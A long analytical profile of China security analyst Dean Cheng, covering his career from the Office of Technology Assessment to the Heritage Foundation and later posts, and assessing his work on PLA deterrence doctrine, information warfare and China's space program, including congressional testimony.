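# Dean Cheng: career, publications and testimony of a China security analyst

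## Education and posts, from Princeton to the Potomac Institute

Dean Cheng is an American analyst of China's military, space program and ideas about information warfare. Since the early 1990s he has worked for a congressional agency, a defense contractor, a naval research center and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington where he spent the longest part of his career. He wrote *Cyber Dragon* (2016), about Chinese cyber and information operations, and has often testified before Congress.

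Most of Cheng's work concerns the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes all of China's armed forces, among them the navy and air force, and answers to the Communist Party. A Congressional Research Service report on China's defense bureaucracy describes the party's Central Military Commission as the military's highest command. Cheng is fluent in Chinese and regularly works from Chinese-language material.

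Most public information about Cheng's career comes from short biographies that employers post and conference organizers copy. Several are on the website of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the US-China Commission), a bipartisan body that holds hearings and reports to Congress each year. The speaker or employer usually supplies these biographies, so two that agree may share a source. The US-China Commission's *Dean Cheng*, from his Heritage years, gives the most complete dates, and this report uses them for his jobs up to 2009.

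### Princeton, MIT and the Office of Technology Assessment

Cheng earned a bachelor's degree in politics from Princeton in 1986 and studied for a doctorate at MIT, according to *Dean Cheng*, his staff page at the Heritage Foundation, his former employer. The page doesn't include the dates or field of his doctoral study, and none of his biographies lists a completed doctorate.

*Mr. Dean Cheng*, a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission biography from his years at the naval research center, lists an early job that few other sources mention, as a researcher at the Institute for Foreign Policy Analysis. The institute is a private Massachusetts nonprofit that studies defense and foreign policy, is funded by foundations and government contracts, and publishes some of its work. The biography gives no dates for the job, but his other posts fill nearly all the time from 1993 on, so he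 probably held it in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

From 1993 to 1995 Cheng was an analyst at the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that advised Congress on science and technology. Congressional committees requested its studies, and the Government Printing Office sold them to the public. Congress closed the agency in 1995.

Cheng's biographies describe his work at the Office of Technology Assessment as research on China's defense industry, and one of the agency's papers supports this. *Other Approaches to Civil-Military Integration* (1995) compares the Chinese and Japanese arms industries, and its staff list names Cheng as the only analyst, alongside a project director and two more senior managers. He may well have drafted much of the text, but the paper has no chapter bylines and, according to its foreword, the agency alone is responsible for the content. The full paper is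 free on Princeton University's website.

The House Armed Services Committee had asked whether other countries' experience could help the United States bring its defense and commercial industries closer together. "Civil-military integration" meant sharing fixed costs between the two by using common technologies, workers, equipment or buildings. This could happen within a factory, within a company whose divisions shared staff and research, or across an industrial sector that drew on the same technology. China was topical because Deng Xiaoping had switched many arms plants to making civilian goods, and Defense Secretary William Perry had opened talks with Beijing about the conversion.

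According to the paper, the Pentagon could learn little from China's experience, because Chinese defense technology was far less sophisticated than American and the state still controlled almost all of the arms industry. The paper gave another reason to watch the effort, which might modernize China's economy and in time feed technology back into its defense industry. Cheng remained interested in that question. When the naval blogger CDR Salamander (2026) announced him as a podcast guest three decades later, in *China, Setting the Conditions*, the first topic was mobilization and "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of building one industrial and technical base for both military and civilian needs.

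### Research for government clients: SAIC and CNA

In 1996 Cheng moved to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large defense contractor, where he was a senior analyst until 2001. The NDIA's *Dean Cheng*, a defense industry association's speaker page, gives the company's current name as Leidos. Government agencies hire such firms for particular jobs. The agency that pays for a study is its main reader, and the study normally becomes public only if that agency releases it. Cheng's biographies do not name any of his work from these five years.

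Cheng then worked from 2001 to 2009 at CNA, the nonprofit that runs the Center for Naval Analyses. The center is a federally funded research and development center, a nonprofit body that does long-term research for a government sponsor, in this case chiefly the Navy. Its analysts have steadier work than a contractor's and closer access to the sponsor's problems. Their studies go first to the sponsor. CNA publishes some of them, and others stay inside the government.

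Cheng worked in Project Asia, a unit that later became the China Studies Division. He wrote there on PLA doctrine, Chinese ideas about mobilization (how a country shifts its people and industry onto a war footing) and China's space capabilities. His CNA-era biography mentions papers and book chapters on the Chinese space program, and quotations in *Space News* and the *Christian Science Monitor*. He had already spoken at the Heritage Foundation and at George Washington University's Space Policy Institute, both of which later gave him posts. In 2007 he testified at a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing on China's military modernization, the first of four hearings that the commission's *Dean Cheng* lists up to 2019.

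### The Heritage Foundation

Cheng left CNA in 2009 and appears to have joined Heritage that same year, which fits the later dates in his career, though no biography gives the month. He started as a research fellow in the Asian Studies Center and still held that title in January 2011, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Dean Cheng* (2011). By the time he left Heritage, he was senior research fellow for Chinese political and security affairs.

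Heritage is funded by private donations and does not do contract research for the government. It aims to move policy in a conservative direction, and it writes for members of Congress and their staff, officials, journalists and supporters. It publishes nearly all its work free online because it needs people outside the organization to read it.

The change in Cheng's output is clear from one page of the Heritage Foundation's list of his publications, which shows ten items from early June to mid-October 2012. All but one, a 41-minute read on American forces in Asia, take six minutes or less to read. The full list has at least 26 such pages. Several titles take sides in what were then current debates in Washington. One ties tensions in the South China Sea to the danger of defense budget cuts, and another warns that an arms trade treaty could interfere with supplying Taiwan. Not all the items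 were hawkish, and one from July called a Chinese state firm's purchase of the Canadian oil company Nexen good for American interests.

The Office of Technology Assessment's main report on civil-military integration laid out three strategies for Congress, with the benefits and risks of each. A Heritage Foundation paper normally ends with recommendations for Congress or the administration, and the foundation then promotes the paper. The June 14, 2022, issue of Heritage's email newsletter, *Asia Insights Weekly*, led with Cheng's new paper on space and its recommendation that the United States sustain both its government and commercial space efforts.

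He also wrote quick commentary for a general audience, some of it collected on the *Dean Cheng* author page of The Daily Signal, then Heritage's news site. His 2022 pieces there range from a neutral account of NASA's asteroid-deflection test to an attack on the secretary of state, "Blinken in Multiverse of Biden Madness, China Edition", which CNA probably would not have published.

It is harder to judge how far the move changed his analysis, rather than its presentation, because little of his earlier work for sponsors is available for comparison. He continued to write for specialists. While at Heritage he published on deterrence in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a military journal, contributed a chapter on Chinese lessons from the Gulf wars to a volume from the Army's Strategic Studies Institute, and co-wrote a RAND Corporation study on the US-Japan alliance. He still covered the subjects he had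 worked on at CNA, especially doctrine and space. At Heritage he also began to make regular recommendations, which he was free to publish under his own name within days of an event.

Cheng was still at Heritage in February 2022, when he appeared before the US-China Commission again. The latest items on his staff page date from September 29 of that year, and the page now describes him as a former fellow. He therefore left in late 2022 or soon after.

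### Posts since Heritage

His next post was at the U.S. Institute of Peace, an independent, federally funded body that Congress created in 1984 to help prevent and settle conflicts abroad. According to his profile there, he was senior advisor to the China program and came directly from Heritage. The profile gives no start date, but the earliest of its recent items is a podcast of July 1, 2024, about China's mission to the far side of the moon, so he started between late 2022 and mid-2024. Other items that year covered a Chinese-Philippine agreement over a disputed shoal, the US national security advisor's trip to Beijing, and Taiwan.

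By November 2024 he also held a non-resident senior fellowship at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, according to The Wire China's *Dean Cheng on the U.S.-China Space Race* (2024). The institute is a nonprofit near Washington that studies science, technology and national security. Government contracts pay for much of its work, and it publishes some of the results. "Non-resident" generally means an affiliation rather than a full-time staff job. The institute's *Dean Cheng, Senior Fellow* omits "non-resident" and gives his specialty as the US relationship with China.

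The third affiliation is a non-resident fellowship at George Washington University's Space Policy Institute, an academic center that teaches and does research on space policy. University funds, grants and gifts support centers of this kind, and their scholars normally publish openly. Richter describes the institute's experts as training future policymakers and industry leaders in *The New Space Race*, a feature in the university's research magazine. The evidence for Cheng's connection is weaker. It comes from podcast notices rather than a university page, and the earliest clear notice dates from June 2025.

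The Institute of Peace, meanwhile, nearly ceased to function. President Trump ordered it cut to the legal minimum in February 2025 and fired most of its board in March. The administration then handed its $500 million headquarters to another federal agency and dismissed nearly all the staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings*. In May a federal judge found the board firings unlawful and declared the transfers void, Lucas (2025) reported for NPR. Newsday reported that an appeals court suspended that ruling on June 27, returning control to the administration. The case was still open in the fall of 2026, when Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026) reported that the appeals court had set arguments for November.

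No official source gives the date Cheng left his post there, and the notices from these months conflict. The podcast entries in the table come from *Podcast appearances and mentions of dean cheng* on Ivy.fm, an aggregator that reprints each show's description of its guest. The last row comes from the Space Symposium's speaker page, *Dean Cheng*.

| Date | Where | Institute of Peace? | Years at Heritage |
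|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The Wire China | Yes | Not given |
| June 7, 2025 | *The DownLink* podcast | No | Not given |
| September 29, 2025 | *Midrats* podcast | Yes | 13 |
| March 4, 2026 | *From the Crows' Nest* podcast | No | Not given |
| March 9, 2026 | *Midrats* podcast | No | 14 |
| April 2026 | Space Symposium | No | Not given |

The September 2025 entry doesn't fit the others and is probably an old text that nobody had updated. By then the institute had lost nearly all its staff and had been back under the administration's control for three months. Cheng's post most likely ended with the mass dismissals in the spring of 2025. But an advisor's contract need not end on the same day as an employee's, and the post's omission from a podcast notice is weak evidence that he had left. He clearly held the post from at least July to November 2024.

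The two *Midrats* notices also account for most of the confusion about Heritage. Both describe Cheng, in almost the same wording, as "recently retired" from the foundation, but the September 2025 notice gives his service there as 13 years and the March 2026 notice gives it as 14. Thirteen fits the dates better, since he was there from 2009 to late 2022, or about 13 years. Fourteen works only if the first and last calendar years are both counted in full. The Heritage staff page can also mislead, because the 13 years it mentions are his combined time at SAIC and CNA, from 1996 to 2009.

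## Writings on Chinese military doctrine and information warfare

China has not fought a war since 1979, so outsiders have no recent combat record from which to judge how the PLA would fight. In his published work, Cheng relies instead on what the PLA writes for its own officers. He reads textbooks, military encyclopedias, official glossaries and journals in Chinese, compares how they define a term, and infers what Chinese commanders would try to do in a crisis or war.

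These sources vary in authority. The PLA's glossary sets its standard vocabulary, while a journal article may give only one officer's opinion. Many of the textbooks come from the Academy of Military Science, which Cheng described as the PLA's leading brain trust in his 2022 testimony to the US-China Commission, *PLA Perspectives on Network Warfare in "Informationized Local Wars"*. His notes identify each source, but his main text often goes straight from a single textbook to "the Chinese view", so readers have to check the notes to see how much evidence supports the phrase.

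### Deterrence and *weishe*

In *Chinese Views on Deterrence*, a three-page article for *Joint Force Quarterly*, Cheng (2011) starts with the word *weishe*, which the Chinese translate as "deterrence". American strategists generally use "deterrence" for a threat that keeps an adversary from doing something. Thomas Schelling, whose 1966 book *Arms and Influence* is a standard work on the subject, used a separate word, "compellence", for a threat that makes an adversary do something.

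Cheng then examines how PLA sources use the term *weishe*. The PLA's encyclopedia defines a strategy of *weishe* as showing or threatening force "in order to compel an opponent to submit". A textbook by two generals, Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi, gives it two functions, dissuading an opponent from one course and persuading him to take another. A set of national defense teaching materials adds that an attacker can also use it, by convincing the defender that resistance would not be worth the losses. Cheng concludes that *weishe* covers both of Schelling's terms, deterrence and compellence. It would include both a threat to stop Taiwan from declaring independence and a threat to make it accept unification.

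He also concludes that the PLA treats deterrence as a means to a political goal, whereas American officials often speak of deterring attacks in space or cyberspace as a goal in itself. In the Chinese texts, the state may pursue its political goal with any part of its "comprehensive national power", which includes economic, diplomatic and scientific strength as well as military force.

Cheng's argument is weakest when he moves from definitions to events. He writes that observers should see several recent Chinese actions as *weishe*, including the harassment of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and naval operations in the Gulf of Aden. He cites no Chinese source for this, and the Gulf of Aden patrols had the obvious purpose of protecting merchant ships from Somali pirates. The contrast with Western thinking is also less sharp than it first looks. In a later Heritage paper, *Evolving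 Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* (2017), Cheng quotes a general Western definition of deterrence and says it leaves room for coercion. His contrast is with the narrower usage of Schelling and his followers.

The 2017 paper applies the same reading to nuclear weapons. Its main source is a textbook of the Second Artillery, as China's missile force was called until the end of 2015, when it became the Rocket Force. Cheng finds in it a "deterrence ladder" of seven steps:

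1. Show nuclear missiles in the media.
2. Raise the readiness of warheads and launchers.
3. Display real capability through parades, exercises and visits by foreign attachés.
4. Manipulate tension with deployments, misleading signals and simulated launches.
5. Launch missiles into designated areas of land or sea.
6. Launch them close to an adversary's forces or territory.
7. Announce a lower threshold for nuclear use.

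At the seventh step, China might say it could respond with nuclear weapons to a conventional attack on a nuclear power station, a large dam or the capital, which would depart from its declared no-first-use policy. Cheng also infers a special role for missiles such as the DF-21, which has conventional and nuclear versions. Firing a conventional one would demonstrate its reach and remind the adversary of the nuclear version, which might be in the same unit, without an explicit threat. He recommended that the United States modernize its own arsenal and consider returning tactical nuclear weapons to the Pacific.

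Cheng was cautious about the size of China's nuclear force. In 2011 he thought China might be moving from a minimum deterrent, able to hit a handful of cities, to a somewhat larger one. In 2017 he found little open-source evidence of a force big enough to attack an adversary's nuclear weapons. In August 2022 he wrote in *Divergent U.S. and Chinese Views of Information, Deterrence, and Future Warfare* that this "may be changing", because China had built hundreds of missile silos in its western desert. A summary of a September 2025 podcast interview on Ivy.fm lists a significant Chinese nuclear expansion among the main points.

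The silos changed Cheng's assessment. The ladder comes from a 2003 textbook, and he used it almost unchanged in 2017 and again in 2022, adding only that the Rocket Force "presumably" follows it. Other parts of the 2022 article were also out of date. Cheng wrote that Chinese and Indian troops had confronted each other on their border without violence, although a clash in the Galwan Valley had killed 20 Indian soldiers in June 2020. He should have mentioned the clash, which strengthens his point that Beijing accepts more risk with nuclear-armed neighbors than the Cold War powers did.

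Other analysts have drawn on his account of *weishe*. Sundquist (2024), in an overview of Chinese thinking about strategic deterrence, calls him an expert on the subject and quotes him on how little discussion of conventional deterrence appears in the Chinese literature. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations uses his definition to interpret a Chinese essay on deterrence in cyberspace.

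### *Cyber Dragon* and information dominance

In *Cyber Dragon* (Praeger, 2016), Cheng applied the same method to Chinese hacking and information warfare. Cheng, then at the Heritage Foundation, wrote in a note for booksellers that people too often discuss Chinese cyber activity without considering the doctrine and strategy behind it. He presented hacking and political warfare as parts of an effort to win information dominance, the ability to gather, move and use information better than an opponent while denying the opponent the same. The chapters listed by the bookseller Abbey's (2016) follow this argument, from Chinese views of information and Party control to wartime campaigns, space and the organizations involved. His later testimony and articles cover the same ground and are free to read.

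Cheng writes that Chinese leaders see information as the basis of economic and military power, so they need it to move quickly. But they also see its free flow as a threat to Communist Party rule, and they probably blame the Soviet collapse in part on Mikhail Gorbachev's loosening of controls. Because networks cross borders, he argues, the Party must control what enters China as well as censor information at home, so it seeks influence over how the global internet works and who governs it.

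Other specialists interpreted the Party's motives similarly. Catherine Lotrionte of Georgetown University said that China's leaders see information as a tool for staying in power, according to USNI News (2017). She was speaking on a panel with Cheng the day Heritage launched the book in March 2017. *China's Quest for Political Control and Military Supremacy in the Cyber Domain* (2018), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, described the Party as treating threats to its control of cyberspace as existential.

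Cheng makes the military part of the argument most clearly in *Getting to Where the PLA Needs to Be*, his testimony of June 20, 2019. PLA writers expect future wars to be contests between "systems-of-systems", whole networks of sensors, weapons and commanders. The side whose network holds together better wins, even if the other side still has most of its tanks and aircraft. Defense alone cannot secure information dominance, so the PLA plans to attack the enemy's networks from the start. Between well-matched opponents, dominance will probably be local and brief, which gives the weaker side a chance if it can concentrate its effort at the right place and time.

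Information warfare involves several kinds of operation. Electronic warfare targets signals, for instance by jamming radars and radios. It matters so much because electronics account for 20 percent of the cost of a modern warship, 45 percent of a missile and 66 percent of a satellite, according to one PLA analysis. Network warfare targets the information inside the systems. The PLA plans to run the two together as "integrated network-electronic warfare" and to add physical attacks on places such as command posts and server farms. An air defense network might fail because jamming has blinded its radars, false data has entered its computers or a missile has hit its headquarters. Space operations protect or cut off the information that satellites supply. Psychological operations wear down the will of commanders, troops and the public.

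Cheng uses the Balkan wars of the 1990s to illustrate the weaker side's chances. He cites a claim in Chinese textbooks that Serbian hackers got into the networks of the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt*, but does not say whether it is true. The story is good evidence of what PLA officers learn, but not that such an attack would work.

### Political warfare before the shooting starts

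Chinese doctrine groups political warfare under the "three warfares": public opinion warfare, psychological warfare and legal warfare, which uses law to justify China's actions and constrain an opponent's. All three go on in peacetime. In 2011 Cheng linked China's new 24-hour English-language news service to the three warfares because it let Beijing tell its own story to foreign audiences.

A military cannot map an enemy's networks after war breaks out, so, as Cheng reads the Chinese texts, it has to do a good deal of spying on them beforehand. Intrusions that are discovered can also serve as *weishe*, because a government that finds Chinese hackers in its systems cannot be sure what they have left behind and may be more cautious in a crisis.

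Cheng also applies this to nuclear strategy. Washington and Moscow came to believe that some openness about nuclear forces made a crisis safer. Cheng thinks Beijing may prefer uncertainty, and may probe the networks through which the United States controls its nuclear weapons so that American leaders doubt them. He expects this to reduce stability. He infers this from general writings on information deterrence and presents it as a possibility.

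He also describes a possible ladder for information deterrence, which begins with publicized tests of new technology, moves to displays of equipment and exercises, and ends with real attacks, such as disrupting email or a power grid. Cheng takes it from one article by Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy of Military Science. The Council on Foreign Relations article discusses the same essay, which stood out because most open Chinese writing doubts that deterrence works in cyberspace. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the doubters are writing about deterring cyberattacks on one's own networks, while Cheng is writing about using cyber operations to get one's way on other issues. Still, a single essay is weak evidence that the PLA as a whole might follow this ladder.

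How far this sets China apart is debatable. USNI News reported that at the 2017 panel another speaker, Saunders, said Chinese leaders "don't really respect the boundary between peacetime and wartime", and Lotrionte said the United States keeps the two separate. Cheng took a more moderate position in 2022, writing that every state collects intelligence on rivals and partners, but that China differs in its growing effort to dominate information in peace as well as war.

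Artusy and Gioe (2018) published an independent review, *Information Dominance between War and Peace*, in the *International Journal of Intelligence and CounterIntelligence*. They write that the book helps distill and explain China's approach. They also note that Chinese activity in cyberspace is harder to discern from doctrinal and bureaucratic developments than its conventional military growth is. This is a difficulty for a book that relies so heavily on doctrine. They add that the series editor, James Jay Carafano, was Cheng's colleague at Heritage.

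### Book chapters and testimony on military matters

Cheng's chapter "Chinese Lessons from the Gulf Wars" appeared in 2011 in *Chinese Lessons from Other People's Wars*, edited by Andrew Scobell, Roy Kamphausen and David Lai, according to a U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission biography. Returning to the subject in his 2019 testimony, Cheng said the PLA concluded from the 1991 war against Iraq that the side with better technology could set the terms of a conflict, and that command, communications and intelligence mattered most. In 2003, Chinese analysts saw American-led ground, naval and air forces work together much more smoothly, and attributed this to better information. The PLA's planning guidelines changed accordingly. In 1993 they called for preparing for local wars under "high-technology conditions", and by 2015 for "informationized local wars", in which information itself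 is the center of the fight.

"The PLA's Wartime Structure" followed in 2015, in *The PLA as Organization v. 2.0*, edited by Kevin Pollpeter and Kenneth Allen. The timing was unlucky because on December 31 of that year China began the largest reorganization in the PLA's history, replacing its seven military regions with five "war zones". In 2022, Cheng told the US-China Commission that each war zone has a permanent joint headquarters, so officers from different services work together before a war begins. He added that army officers had always commanded the old regions, while air force and navy officers now led several of the war zones.

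Cheng first appeared before the U.S.–China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2007. He appeared again on January 27, 2011, at the hearing "China's Active Defense Strategy and Its Regional Impact", and in 2019 at "'World-Class' Military: Assessing China's Global Military Ambitions". On February 17, 2022, he testified on network warfare at "China's Cyber Capabilities: Warfare, Espionage, and Implications for the United States". The biography the commission filed for the 2022 hearing includes the title of the 2011 hearing.

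### Statements on artificial intelligence

Cheng has said little about AI in print, and most of it reports Chinese views. In June 2019 he listed the growth of AI among the changes that Chinese writers saw transforming industry, and said they expected sensors and weapons to process more information themselves, which would spare commanders from overload. In February 2022 he told the commission that the PLA had added "intelligence-ization" to its older goals of mechanizing and informationizing its forces. He explained the term as putting more AI and machine learning into weapons and other systems, and thought the main purpose was probably to handle the huge flow of data. That August he said China's approach to information would shape AI, quantum computing and space operations.

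In 2026, CDR Salamander announced another *Midrats* podcast interview with Cheng. The host's planned topics included Chinese political warfare, "including efforts against US AI/data centers". The announcement does not include Cheng's opinions.

### Doctrine as evidence of capability

One objection to Cheng's method is that textbooks and official plans describe what an army would like to do, which may be far from what it can do. These sources can also be incomplete. Cheng told the commission that the PLA had not published the text of the new joint-operations doctrine it issued in November 2020, so he had to work from a defense ministry press conference and articles about the document.

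Cheng's best reply is in the last pages of his 2019 testimony, where he compares the doctrine with what China had built and tested. The Pentagon expected the PLA's marine force to grow from 10,000 troops to 30,000. China had tested anti-satellite weapons repeatedly since 2007, and American intelligence believed it had begun to issue them to military units. It had also put its space, network and electronic warfare forces into one new organization, the Strategic Support Force, which was consistent with the writings on information dominance. Much of this evidence comes from the US government, so it is a fair check on the Chinese texts.

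The comparison shows that the PLA spends money and reorganizes broadly in line with what it writes, but it cannot show that officers could hold a joint operation together while an enemy jams their radios and destroys their headquarters. One of the examples is also weaker now. Cheng called the Strategic Support Force "a truly innovative approach" in 2022, but China abolished it in April 2024 and divided its work among separate space, cyber and information forces. The doctrine may well have survived, but the PLA's organizational structure was a less reliable guide to it than Cheng had thought.

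Cheng has continued to discuss information dominance in interviews, including *China's Quest for Information Dominance*, an undated episode of the electronic warfare podcast From the Crows' Nest from his time at the Institute of Peace, and another in March 2026. The March interview came after China announced on January 24, 2026, that it was investigating the PLA's top general, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of its Joint Staff Department, Liu Zhenli. Their removal left only one general on the Central Military Commission alongside Xi Jinping, according to *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

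Cheng published an article on the purges in February 2024 and discussed them again on March 9, 2026, in an interview for Midrats (2026). The interview's chapter list also includes combat experience, realistic training and how Chinese equipment performs in other countries' wars. The published summary lists the topics but not his conclusions. These topics matter for judging whether the PLA can fight as its textbooks describe, because joint operations depend on senior commanders who know their jobs and trust one another.

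## Studies of China's space program and testimony to Congress

Cheng specialized in China's space program at CNA, well before he wrote a book on cyber operations. In August 2006 he wrote in *Space News* that the program deserved more attention, and a Congressional Research Service (2007) report cited the article. In 2012 he published "China's Military Role in Space" in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, an Air Force journal.

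He has also given evidence on space, in person or in writing, at least six times. The less prominent occasions include his written remarks for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's hearing *Implications of China's Military and Civil Space Programs* on May 11, 2011. He appeared at the same commission's hearing *China's Space and Counterspace Programs* on February 18, 2015, and at the House Space Subcommittee's hearing *Are We Losing the Space Race to China?* on September 27, 2016.

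### Space and comprehensive national power

On January 11, 2007, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile and left a huge cloud of debris in orbit. On March 30, Cheng appeared for CNA before the US-China Commission. The agenda of the hearing, *China's Military Modernization and Its Impact on the United States* (2007), lists him on a panel about the PLA's objectives in space.

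Cheng told the commissioners not to view the Chinese program "through the lens of Apollo or Soyuz". The American and Soviet programs had begun mainly with military intelligence. China apparently had no satellites to warn of missile launches, and Chinese writings gave prestige a much larger role. The program's purpose was to add to China's comprehensive national power. Satellites let Beijing verify treaties, watch troop movements and broadcast abroad, and it could share the data with governments it chose.

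Cheng called China a space power "of the first tier", comparable to the United States and Russia. He meant a country with the will, money, people and facilities to use space independently, and the missile test had shown that China could also deny space to others. The ranking was generous by most measures, since China had flown only two crewed missions and had not yet sent a probe to the Moon.

He also rejected the idea that a "rogue" PLA had acted alone. PLA writers believed that joint operations depended on satellites, so a professional military would prepare to fight in space, and the Party had given it that job. Yet he told the same hearing that nobody outside China knew who had taken part in the decision. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because doctrine can show that the test suited the PLA's aims but not that Party leaders had weighed the debris and the diplomatic consequences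 beforehand. Beijing took twelve days to respond to the outcry, which could mean either poor coordination or deliberate silence.

His one recommendation was to study Chinese decision-making more closely. He worried that in a crisis American officials would not know whom to call.

By 2022 Cheng was paying more attention to trade and infrastructure. *Meeting China's Space Challenge* (Cheng, 2022), a Heritage paper of June 14, examined Beijing's latest white paper on space, whose five-year plans included a reusable launcher and a new navigation system. He was most concerned about the "Space Silk Road". China builds pipelines, power grids and telephone networks abroad under its Belt and Road Initiative, and these can use Beidou, the Chinese counterpart of GPS, for positioning and timing. A country that relies on them, he wrote, "may find it almost impossible" to separate itself from China, even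 after a change of government.

The paper gives no example of Beijing using Beidou this way. Many receivers can also use several navigation systems at once, so a network that uses Beidou need not depend on it alone. The risk is greater where a Chinese company chooses the equipment and maintains it for years.

The broader claim that China's space program serves the whole range of state aims is now close to official opinion in Washington. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025) describes a "whole-of-government campaign" across military, commercial and civil fields. The commission had heard from Cheng repeatedly, so its agreement with him is not entirely independent.

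### Civil and military programs

In *Prospects for U.S.-China Space Cooperation*, his April 9 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Cheng (2014) made his most detailed case that the program's civil and military sides cannot be cleanly separated. The PLA's General Armaments Department ran all the launch sites, mission control centers and tracking ships. Its director, General Zhang Youxia, also commanded the human spaceflight program. Two state-owned companies, each thought to employ more than 100,000 people, built the country's missiles as well as its rockets and satellites. Research academies within one of them made both the Long March space rocket and the DF-21 missile, which served as the launch vehicle for China's anti-satellite weapon.

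The China National Space Administration, which foreigners often treat as China's NASA, had far less power. Cheng noticed that Chinese press reports usually introduced its head first as a vice minister of industry, then as deputy director of the defense-industry agency, and only then as head of the space agency.

This is better evidence than much of his work on doctrine, because it concerns who ran the facilities rather than what officers wrote. The PLA later abolished the General Armaments Department in its reorganization, but in 2022 Cheng noted that a general, Li Shangfu, still headed human spaceflight. Beijing removed Li as defense minister in 2023 and announced an investigation of Zhang in January 2026. Crews kept flying to China's space station after Li's removal, so the program does not seem to depend much on who commands it.

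Private companies complicate the argument. China opened its space industry to them in 2014, and Cheng told The Wire China in 2024 that although many were offshoots of the large state companies, some had real shareholders and venture capital. He therefore began to stress what the state could demand of them. In his foreword to Roll and Du Bois's *Redshift* (2025), a September report on Chinese space companies, he wrote that every firm has a Party committee with final authority, and that military-civil fusion and China's mobilization laws would let the leadership use any firm's staff, equipment and intellectual property in a crisis or war. He raised military-civil fusion again before Congress that December, according to Craig (2025), in *Congress warned that the U.S. faces a new space race with China*.

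That claim is about what Beijing could do in an emergency, and it reveals less about daily practice than his 2014 evidence did. Besha (2025), a former China specialist at NASA, told the same December hearing that space is dual-use for all the major powers, and the US military runs GPS. Cheng had conceded in 2014 that military participation was "hardly unique" to China. China differs in having no strong civilian agency for a foreign partner to deal with.

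### Cooperation and the Wolf Amendment

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a condition in NASA's annual funding law, has barred the agency from most bilateral dealings with China unless it first certifies to Congress that an exchange carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. Cheng's Senate testimony does not mention the amendment, but his reasons for caution also support keeping it.

Cheng's main concern was that any joint project would probably involve the PLA, and the United States could not be sure who else would benefit. Even China's annual spending on space was secret. He also recalled the Cox report, a congressional investigation into American companies that had shared technical information with China in the 1990s. Their advice on the nose fairing of a Long March rocket had led to improvements in Chinese ballistic missiles.

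Cheng doubted that China wanted much cooperation. It could do most things for itself, and earlier ventures with the Soviet Union, the United States and Europe had ended badly. It would also insist on being a full and equal partner because of its memory of the "unequal treaties" of the nineteenth century. Cheng recommended a "go-slow" approach. The two countries might begin by exchanging data they had already collected, such as measurements of the Earth's shape or of the lunar surface, although each would have reason to doubt what the other supplied.

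Samson (2025) argued for more contact with China in testimony to the US-China Commission on April 3. She works for the Secure World Foundation, which promotes the peaceful and sustainable use of space. She said American laws meant to constrain China's program harm the United States "while doing little to impede China's progress". The foundation's *Victoria Samson Testifies Before U.S.-China Commission on China's Space Diplomacy* (2025) lists the Wolf Amendment among the barriers to engagement and mentions her call for coordination on lunar communications and the risk of collisions in orbit.

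Samson's most useful example is a set of 21 voluntary guidelines on the long-term use of space, which a UN committee adopted in 2019 after nearly a decade of work. All 92 member states had to agree. At one point Russia nearly stopped the talks, and China broke with Russia to keep them going. But she also noted that China had let rocket debris fall on neighboring countries, and that the ban on space weapons it proposed with Russia had no means of verification.

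The guidelines came from multilateral talks, which the amendment does not restrict. They show that China will negotiate over rules, which is different from sharing a project with NASA. But Cheng's argument that China needs no American help also weakens the case for the restriction, since it does little harm to a self-sufficient program. Protecting American technology is a better reason for the law, but Cheng's main example of that concern involved private satellite companies rather than NASA.

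The law also allows the kind of exchange he recommended. In late 2023 NASA used the certification procedure to let researchers it funded apply to study lunar samples from China's Chang'e-5 mission, which seems sensible. Collision warnings would also be good to exchange, because both sides lose if a crash fills an orbit with debris.

### The value of a steady plan

Cheng's third long-running claim is that China gains from choosing goals and keeping to them. In his 2022 paper he complained that NASA had commissioned one plan after another to return to the Moon since the last Apollo landing in 1972, and that new administrations had canceled or changed them. He wrote that China "arguably has done a far better job" of keeping programs and funding stable. He recommended that Congress budget over longer periods and buy rockets and satellites several years at a time, as it had done with aircraft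 carriers.

The paper also recommended that the government lower regulatory and tax barriers for commercial space companies, and that the Biden administration drop a plan to give the National Transportation Safety Board more oversight of launches. It recommended that Congress spend some of the Space Force's new money on studies of strategy, because the service had not yet worked out how war in space differs from war on land, at sea or in the air.

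Cheng told The Wire China that state companies know from China's five-year plans how many rockets and satellites to build, but that firms with 100,000 employees and no need to watch their costs are rarely innovative. He preferred American private industry to NASA's own Space Launch System rocket, which he said cost an "unsustainable" $4 billion a launch. NASA's inspector general had reached about the same figure in 2022, but that figure included the crew capsule and ground systems.

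By the time he wrote the foreword to *Redshift*, Cheng was more worried. He wrote that the Party had recognized that its state companies were unlikely to be flexible, and had added private firms to its long-term plans to get new technology and lower costs. The Commercial Space Federation, the industry's trade association, published *Redshift*, which recommends removing policy and regulatory obstacles for American space companies. Cheng's foreword recommends no policies, but it lends his authority to the report, and the federation's members would benefit if Congress became alarmed.

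The report also overstates China's punctuality in saying that it is meeting "all deadlines" in deep space. According to Cheng's Senate testimony, observers in 2014 expected China to return lunar samples in 2017 or 2018 and have a space station by 2020. China returned its first samples in December 2020 and finished the station in 2022, both about two years late. Cheng is right about China's persistence, but its dates are less reliable.

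### The December 2025 hearing

The House space subcommittee considered the same question at a hearing on December 4, 2025. The hearing was to examine "the benefits of a consistent political direction" in China, according to its charter, the House Science Committee's *Strategic Trajectories* (2025). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, cited the federation's report in his written statement.

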